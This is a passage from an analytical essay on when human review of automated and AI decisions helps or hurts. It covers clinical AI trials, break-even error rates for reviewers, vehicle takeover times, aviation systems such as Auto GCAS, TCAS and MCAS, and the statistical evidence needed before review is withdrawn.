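In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports their results as effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Working together produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

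Comparisons with language models have also mostly found that doctors using the model do no better than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to solve, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Access to the model made no significant difference, although the model alone scored far higher than either group. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the physicians hadn't used the model well. They built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the doctor, then compared the two analyses and criticised both. Their 70 physicians improved, and the remaining gap between them and the model alone was not statistically significant. *RareLens* (2026) tested a model for rare diseases.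 Doctors with the model did much better than doctors without it, but only about half as well as the model alone.

| Study and measure | Human alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median reasoning score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean score | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first |
| *RareLens*, full success on rare-disease cases | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |
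| Knee MRI experiment, accuracy | 87.2% | about 91% | 96.4% |

The pattern extends beyond language models and written cases. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covered 8,723 readings across six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

The knee experiment is an exception. The AI was right on about 91% of readings, and clinicians were more accurate with its help than either they or the AI were alone. They saw the patient's medical history as well as the scan, and the sports medicine experts among them were right 96.5% of the time without help. Outside medicine, *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a coding benchmark where the AI alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. People seem to improve results most when they are better than the AI at the task or have information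 it lacks.

Tests on written cases probably overstate the AI's ability, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that recent meta-analyses favour doctors with language models over doctors alone, but that their results vary a lot between studies and carry a substantial risk of bias.

Most of these trials also tested something slightly different from review, because the doctor made the diagnosis and could accept or ignore the AI's advice. A reviewer starts from the AI's decision and changes it only if there seems to be a good reason. Doctors who stick to their own first idea would do badly in the trials but might do less harm as reviewers.

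Sánchez suggests why AI helps more in some jobs than others. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram at a glance, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. So a doctor may not be able to tell when an AI that is better at diagnosis is right. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, though none of the trials tested it.

### Sending people to the riskier images

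A hospital can give some cases more human attention than others. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In one group of the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and radiologists read most of them once and the riskiest ones twice.

The trial covered 105,934 women. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. To check whether screening still missed dangerous cancers, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI group did no worse.

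Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can remove a good deal of human reading without making screening less safe. If radiologists paid less attention to images with low scores, as the eye-tracking study might suggest, the harm was too small to cancel the gains. But a person still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing the second reader from most images but doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the lowest-risk ones.

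### When review adds errors

Even a fairly good reviewer can make a very accurate system worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 50 of them (0.5%) are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of these, which removes 30 errors, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,950 correct decisions, which adds about 100. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 120.

The point where review stops helping follows from three numbers. Call the system's error rate e, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects d, and the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns f. For each decision, review removes e × d errors on average and adds (1 − e) × f. These are equal when

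e × d = (1 − e) × f, which gives e = f / (d + f).

If a reviewer corrects 60% of the system's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions, review breaks even when the system is wrong about 1.6% of the time (0.01 / 0.61). If the system is wrong less often than that, review adds more errors than it removes.

| Reviewer | Corrects wrong decisions (d) | Overturns right decisions (f) | Break-even error rate |
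|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| One who intervenes readily | 80% | 3% | 3.6% |
| One who rarely intervenes | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Clinicians in the knee experiment | about 67% | about 0.7% | about 1% |

The reviewer who rarely intervenes misses four errors out of five, but can improve a more accurate system than the other reviewers can because they overturn so few correct decisions. The knee figures come from adding up the experiment's results and treating the clinicians as reviewers of the AI. The AI was wrong about 9% of the time, far above the break-even rate of 1%, so it makes sense that the clinicians improved on it. Retinal screening software has a similar error rate. Sánchez reports that in its trial with 900 people, the software detected 87.2% of disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, so roughly one result in ten was wrong. A competent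 human reader would probably reduce those errors, and the argument for leaving the reader out has to rest on cost and access to screening.

A system's error rate can also vary between patients. If it is well above break-even for unusual patients and well below it for routine ones, reviewing only the unusual ones would do better than reviewing everyone or no one.

So far the calculation has treated every error as equally bad, but wrongly overturning a decision is often fairly harmless. If a doctor mistakenly blocks a repeat prescription for acne cream, the patient waits a few days. If the harm of a wrongly overturned decision is c times the harm of an error that gets through, the break-even rate becomes

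e = cf / (d + cf).

When a delay does one hundredth as much harm as an uncaught error, the same reviewer prevents as much harm as they cause if about 0.017% of the system's decisions are wrong, or one in 6,000. In the opening example, review would be worthwhile if each wrongly overturned decision did less than about 30% as much harm as an uncaught error. Wrongly blocking an insulin prescription might do more harm than that.

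The formula leaves out the time that review takes, including the delay for patients whose decisions were already right. It also doesn't account for the fact that reviewers may be better at catching the worst errors. A reviewer who misses small dosing mistakes but always notices a tenfold overdose prevents more harm than their average catch rate suggests. But if Bainbridge is right about vigilance, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so the break-even rate could rise while the system's error rate falls.

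### Can review be improved?

People who want to keep human reviewers can reply that many of these studies tested review processes that were not very well designed. Several remedies have some supporting evidence, mostly from small experiments.

Training is the obvious remedy for automation bias, and the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of that bias. But a 20-hour course did not protect the 44 physicians who received faulty advice. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. Simple warnings seem even less effective. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong did not meaningfully change how medical students made diagnoses.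 The students were already sceptical, which may explain why the warnings had little effect.

Giving reviewers more time may help, but the evidence is indirect. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but also took longer, according to *AI Consilium*. The trial doesn't show whether the extra time or the model's advice raised their scores. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but were less effective under it, which is a reason to doubt that an approval given in a few seconds is much of a safeguard.

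Reviewers could also reach their own answer before seeing the machine's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who did this later corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes, depending on the doctor. They also abandoned some correct diagnoses, though less often. So answering first protects people from the machine's errors but also makes them stick to some of their own.

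Everett and colleagues compared having the doctor answer first with having the AI answer first, and found no significant difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The order may have affected the model as well as the doctors, because the model had access to the doctor's answer when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model went first. A fairer test of independent reading would hide the doctor's answer from the model and the model's answer from the doctor.

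Explanations from the AI have not helped reviewers much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, which was not a significant improvement.

Telling reviewers which answers to distrust looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who received ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The traffic light came from the combined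 ratings of three other language models, so the review was partly automated.

A system can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee experiment estimated that hiding the AI's answer on the riskiest 8% of scans would have cut misleading events by 41.7% while losing only 3.2% of the corrections, but total mistakes would have fallen by just 8.6%. They calculated these figures from the existing answers without running the test again. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) have since developed the idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using a second model to select which predictions to hide from clinicians. Withholding advice can improve human review but can't replace it, because someone competent must still decide the withheld cases.

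Finally, an organisation could plant cases with known errors among the real ones, to keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted case as soon as they have answered might preserve their trust, since they would know the system itself hadn't failed. The trials with deliberately faulty advice show that such tests are practical in a study, but they don't show that the tests keep reviewers alert over months of ordinary work.

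Langer and colleagues also recommend measuring whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs. Without these measurements, a hospital can't know whether its reviewers are above or below break-even. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. To estimate d and f, a hospital could have independent experts judge a random sample of cases, including some that the reviewer overturned. The experts would not see what the system or the reviewer had decided.

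## Who should have the last word when seconds count?

A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can look at it again, but a pilot diving towards a mountain has no time for a second look. Even the right decision won't prevent a crash if the pilot makes it ten seconds too late. For emergencies like this, someone has to settle in advance whose decision stands when the person and the machine disagree.

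### The time budget

To prevent an accident, a person has to detect that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. The car, aircraft or patient then takes time to respond. A person can help only if all of this fits into the time before the harm occurs:

detection + understanding + decision + action + response ≤ time available

Much of the research on human response time concerns self-driving cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases that it cites, the mean takeover time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and those means averaged 2.72 seconds. A car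 at 108 km/h covers about 80 metres in that time, and needs roughly another 65 metres to stop even if the driver brakes hard on a dry road.

A car that gave drivers only the average time to take over would endanger the slower ones, and some are much slower than average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment without any emergency in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over. People generally respond faster when the situation is urgent, but they also tend to overreact.

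Requesting a takeover much earlier doesn't solve the problem. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers get worse when the time allowed is unnecessarily long. To give 25 seconds' warning at 108 km/h, the car would also have to identify the problem from 750 metres away. Some cars, however, issue the request far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping ability and issued the request only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on it would almost certainly have reacted too late.

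The danger doesn't end when the driver takes control, either. Wang and Zhou studied recordings of ordinary driving with driver-assistance systems, including 2,031 occasions when a driver took over while the car was closing in on the one ahead. In 78.5% of them, the cars came nearer to colliding in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average safety margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Takeover time therefore leaves out part of the time a safe recovery needs. These results don't mean the drivers made things worse, because they often step in when the gap is already shrinking and braking takes time to work.

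Pilots at high altitude often have more time to react than drivers, but they may have more to work out, and a fighter pilot may be unable to act at all. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and cause a blackout. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), a pilot who blacks out is completely incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. The aviation website Fighter Sweep describes a dive in which the jet would have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

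### A defibrillator's veto

After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation or a shock. An ambulance often takes more than a few minutes to arrive, so the person best placed to help is usually a bystander who can't read a heart rhythm.

A public defibrillator delivers a shock only if its software detects a rhythm that a shock can correct. Otherwise, pressing the button does nothing. A fully automatic model has no shock button, but the bystander still makes a separate judgement by attaching the pads to someone who has collapsed and isn't breathing normally. A healthy person therefore gets a shock only if the bystander and the software are both wrong.

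The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals for defibrillators are stricter about unnecessary shocks than missed ones. Under these goals, a defibrillator should detect more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the classic shockable rhythm, and withhold the shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms. An unnecessary shock can disrupt a healthy heartbeat. A patient in fibrillation will die without a shock, but a defibrillator that misses the fibrillation checks again after about two minutes of chest compressions.

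### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

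Earlier systems only sounded a warning. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain that this wasn't enough because false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to them, and a disoriented one might pull the wrong way.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. An unwanted pull-up could itself be dangerous in combat or close formation, and pilots who found the system annoying would switch it off and lose its protection. But if the system fails to prevent a crash, the pilot is no worse off than without it.

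To find out what would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then set the system to intervene after the latest moment at which a pilot would normally pull up, but before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. A capable pilot would already have acted by then, so the system takes very little control away from anyone able to use it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

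By 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. The F-22 figure is open to dispute, since Lockheed Martin counted only one of the three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In a 2016 incident the software only sounded an alert, and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft. Still, the F-16 record is strong evidence, because these aircraft were seconds from the ground. A full assessment would also count unwanted pull-ups and any crashes caused by overconfidence. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to rescue them might fly more aggressively.

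The US Navy has since tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. The system intervenes only after the pilot has missed all the visual and audible warnings (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). The testers used 16 of their 64 flights to look for false warnings and unnecessary recoveries.

### Landing without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland lands a light aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, broadcasts its intentions, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It received certification in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency, though more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system.

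On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Emergency Autoland took control of a plane over Colorado in a situation slightly different from the one its designers had in mind, because the pilots were conscious and could have taken over. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. They were in cloud and icing conditions above mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed, so they chose to monitor the system and let it land.

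Letting Autoland engage by itself makes sense because lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they notice anything wrong. The King Air landed safely, but the system repeatedly and wrongly broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. The control tower treated the plane as an aircraft without a working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. Other people act on who they believe is in control, so a machine that takes over should report its own state accurately. One safe landing is weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail. Giving it priority is easy to accept mainly because the usual alternative is an aircraft that nobody on board can fly.

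### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals, then instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

An air traffic controller in Switzerland noticed late that a Russian aircraft and a cargo plane were on a collision course. He was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of his collision warning system and the main telephone lines. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision avoidance systems (TCAS) told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed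 the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The disaster happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's plan would probably have worked if the cargo aircraft had stayed level, as would the TCAS plan if both crews had followed it. Over Japan in January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew had also descended on a controller's instruction while TCAS was instructing them to climb. Their aircraft narrowly missed the other one, but the violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people.

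German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were inconsistent and incomplete. The Russian airline's manual, for example, gave great weight to the controller's role in avoiding collisions. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

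TCAS has priority over a controller because it updates faster than the controller's radar display and coordinates both aircraft, which a controller who doesn't know the TCAS instructions can't do. Its priority doesn't depend on being a better controller in general. In most aircraft a pilot still flies the manoeuvre, and the designers assumed pilots would begin it within about five seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

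Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used switches on the control column to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. The aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots didn't know MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual.

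They did have an override, a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the tail's motor. A different crew had used those switches on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and American regulators sent out instructions, and in March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the switches. But the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to move the tail with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

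Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. So Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard when it had reason to think they might respond too slowly. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time they indicate a high nose, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

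### What separates these cases

| System | Evidence it acts on | Effect of acting wrongly | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic defibrillator | Heart rhythm, after a rescuer has judged that the patient collapsed | A shock that may disrupt a healthy rhythm | Switch it off or disconnect the pads |
| Auto GCAS | Aircraft's position and motion, and a terrain map | A sudden but brief pull-up | Override it or switch it off |
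| Autoland | A button, an inactive pilot or lost cabin pressure | An unplanned landing and disrupted traffic | Disengage it |
| TCAS | Signals exchanged with the other aircraft | An unnecessary climb or descent | Decline to follow it if that would be dangerous |
| Original MCAS | One sensor | Repeated pushes towards the ground | Identify the fault, cut the power and turn a wheel by hand |

A narrow task isn't enough to justify giving a machine priority. MCAS had a much narrower task than Autoland, which has to fly and land an aircraft. A narrow task makes it easier to list what can go wrong, but engineers also have to test how a failure will appear to the people dealing with it. A faulty sensor was foreseeable, but on the MAX it also set off several other warnings, which made the cause harder to identify.

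Independent evidence matters a great deal, but it needn't come from a second sensor. A defibrillator relies on one set of pads, but the bystander's judgement provides a separate check. MCAS used only one sensor, although a second was available.

An override also has to work in the time available, and it is of little use if the person has to keep repeating it. Pilots can stop Auto GCAS without first diagnosing a fault, and it returns control when the danger has passed. The Lion Air captain could stop MCAS for a few seconds at a time, but it kept starting again.

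The most important difference is what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Auto GCAS acts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so even a clumsy recovery is better than none. On both MAX flights, the aircraft was climbing away from the airport and would probably have been fine without MCAS. The case for giving a machine the last word is strong when inaction is very likely to be fatal and the machine can reliably detect this. If doing nothing is usually safe, a wrong intervention does more harm than a missed one, and the person should be able to stop the machine easily.

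### Do these lessons apply to learned systems?

Engineers can calculate when an aircraft will hit a mountain from its speed, its position and the height of the ground, but they have no comparable formula for whether a pedestrian is about to step off the pavement. Cars increasingly use machine learning to recognise such situations, and this software can fail in cases that look ordinary to a person. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. Complaints aren't proof of a defect, but hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close.

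Redundancy is also harder to achieve, because two neural networks trained on similar data may both misread the same unusual image, while two well-separated sensors rarely break the same way at the same moment. A separate, simpler software check could help if it doesn't share the networks' weaknesses.

The approach behind Auto GCAS can still work if engineers let a learned system decide when to act but not what to do. Auto GCAS always performs much the same manoeuvre, which pilots know and engineers have tested. A car could use learned software to recognise a hazard and then apply the brakes within fixed limits on force and duration. Nobody could predict every false alarm, but engineers could limit the harm from each one. They could also first run the software in ordinary traffic without letting it control the brakes, and count how often it would have braked unnecessarily.

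The need for speed justifies giving a machine the last word only when a decision is urgent. That argument applies to a defibrillator, but retinal screening and most prescription renewals can wait for a person, so developers of those systems can't use it.

A driverless taxi is harder to fit into this pattern because it has to act all the time. Engineers can't limit it to one familiar manoeuvre, and in fast traffic doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. Remote help comes too late to prevent an imminent crash, so the car makes the final decision in an emergency, whether or not anyone has shown that it should. The main way to test whether it should is to measure its crash rate over a very large number of miles.

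## How much evidence is needed before human review is withdrawn?

An error rate or crash rate can show how safe a system is, but someone has to decide what rate is safe enough. A hospital, company or regulator needs that decision before it can work out how much evidence it should have before it stops checking individual decisions. The amount is often much larger than people expect, especially when the concern is rare disasters.

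### Safer than whom?

One standard is that a machine should be at least as safe as the average person doing the same job. Kalra and Groves, of the research institute RAND, defended something close to this for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But drunk and exhausted drivers make the average worse, so a sober, careful driver could be in more danger as a passenger in such a car than when driving.

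Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar, that automated vehicles be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) similarly think radiology software should at least meet the professional standards for people who report chest X-rays. Software that performed only as well as a tired doctor would not qualify.

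Experts also make more mistakes than patients may realise. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which evaluators noted missed findings in 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' chest X-ray reports and 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of the diabetic eye disease that a specialist reading centre's standard would identify.

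Many people want machines to be safer than humans by a clear margin. In a Chinese survey, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that the public expected self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. A margin makes sense if the estimate of safety is uncertain, or if one software fault could injure many people at once. But requiring one means that human errors continue to hurt people while the machine improves.

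The most permissive standard is that the system should be no worse than the care people actually get. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. If half of them attended, and doctors found 73% of the disease in those who did, about 37% of all disease would be detected. Software that found 87% would raise this to 44% with the same attendance, and to 70% if easier access brought in 80% of patients. Access could realistically improve, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised completion among young people with diabetes to 100%.

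This standard could justify using a mediocre system in a town without an eye doctor, but not in a clinic that has one. One drawback is that a health service could weaken the requirements for its software by letting its ordinary care get worse.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system handles n cases without causing any serious harm. If its true rate of serious harm is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, known as the 95% upper bound:

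(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A few hundred cases, the size of the early phases in Utah's AI prescribing pilots, can therefore reveal a system that is often dangerous but not one that occasionally kills. If one serious harm occurs in n cases, the upper bound on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 cases.

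Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take billions of miles.

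The rule can still make a system look safer than it is. It assumes that someone would notice every harm, but a patient with missed eye disease may not lose any sight for years. It also assumes that cases are independent, and 30,000 prescriptions for similar patients are weak evidence that the system is safe for an unusual patient. While a doctor still approves each decision, the hospital has to count the decisions that would have caused harm without the doctor's review, since the doctor may have prevented the harm.

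A standard based only on the system's record can also be too strict, because it ignores other evidence. Engineers may know that a pump physically can't deliver more than a certain dose, so they don't need 30,000 patients to confirm it. Testers can also measure something more common than death, such as minor crashes or wrong doses. This takes far fewer cases, but works only if the minor events predict the serious ones.

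### How much a sample can miss

After a hospital withdraws review, it may go on checking a sample of decisions. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a month, of which one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and a doctor checks a random 5%. The doctor sees 100 decisions, and the chance that they include at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The system makes about two serious errors a month, and in nine months out of ten the sample the doctor checks contains neither. Even after a year of checking, there is a 30% chance that the doctor has not seen one. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful.

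Random samples are much better at detecting a sudden breakdown. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 100 decisions would almost certainly include an error. For rarer problems, the hospital could check the riskiest cases instead. If half of the errors were among the riskiest 5% of decisions, checking those decisions would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error in a month. The hospital would also want to keep a small random sample, because it couldn't work out its overall error rate from the riskiest cases alone.

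### The diabetic eye trial

The FDA authorised the retinal screening software IDx-DR after a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff, who led the trial, founded the company that makes the software. The company finalised the software before the trial began. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for it after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them.

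The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease that it detects) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of other patients that it clears) was 90.7%. The targets, discussed with the FDA in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The software also detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

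The sensitivity result was less certain than it sounds because its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, included values below the target. Forty participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that even this would have been high enough to reject the hypothesis that the software was unacceptably poor.

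An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. That test used good images and compared the software's results with those of experts who saw the same images, while the trial used a stricter standard and photographs taken by newly trained staff. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed 13% in the trial.

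### What clinics have found since

The manufacturer of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have used the software (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). Its performance has varied a great deal. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. More than a third got no result, because staff couldn't take a picture or the software rejected the picture. In the American trial, the software gave a result for 96% of participants with a completed reference grading.

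Part of the reason is that the German researchers did not allow staff to retake rejected images or use eye drops to widen the pupils. In the American trial, nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. The German patients who got no result also tended to be older and have poorer sight. Declining to give a result is safe only if the clinic then sends the patient to a specialist, and here the patients who depended on that referral were often at greater risk.

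The software overstated disease severity in 41.0% of patients with a result and understated it in 4.8%. Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, found a similar tendency to overstate severity in Lausanne. Specialists confirmed only one of 74 "moderate" results and none of 28 "severe" ones, but agreed with all 795 results of "no disease".

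Riotto and colleagues go too far in concluding that clinicians can fully trust the software's negative results. By the 3/n rule, 795 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.4%. More importantly, the programme took low-risk patients, and only four of those with readable images had disease worse than mild. Software that missed half of such cases would still have a one in 16 chance of catching all four.

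Measured accuracy also depends on the grading system used. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the software's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another, for the same patients. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* notes that no threshold for this kind of screening is universally accepted.

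### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Software could take over a large amount of routine chest X-ray work by reporting only the images it classifies as normal and leaving the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this approach. The table uses the review's counts for four of the studies. Vasilev and colleagues calculated some of those counts from published accuracy figures.

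| People in the study | Images cleared as normal | Abnormal images among those cleared | Share of all abnormal images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients | 130 of 1,529 | 10, or 1 in 13 | 0.9% |
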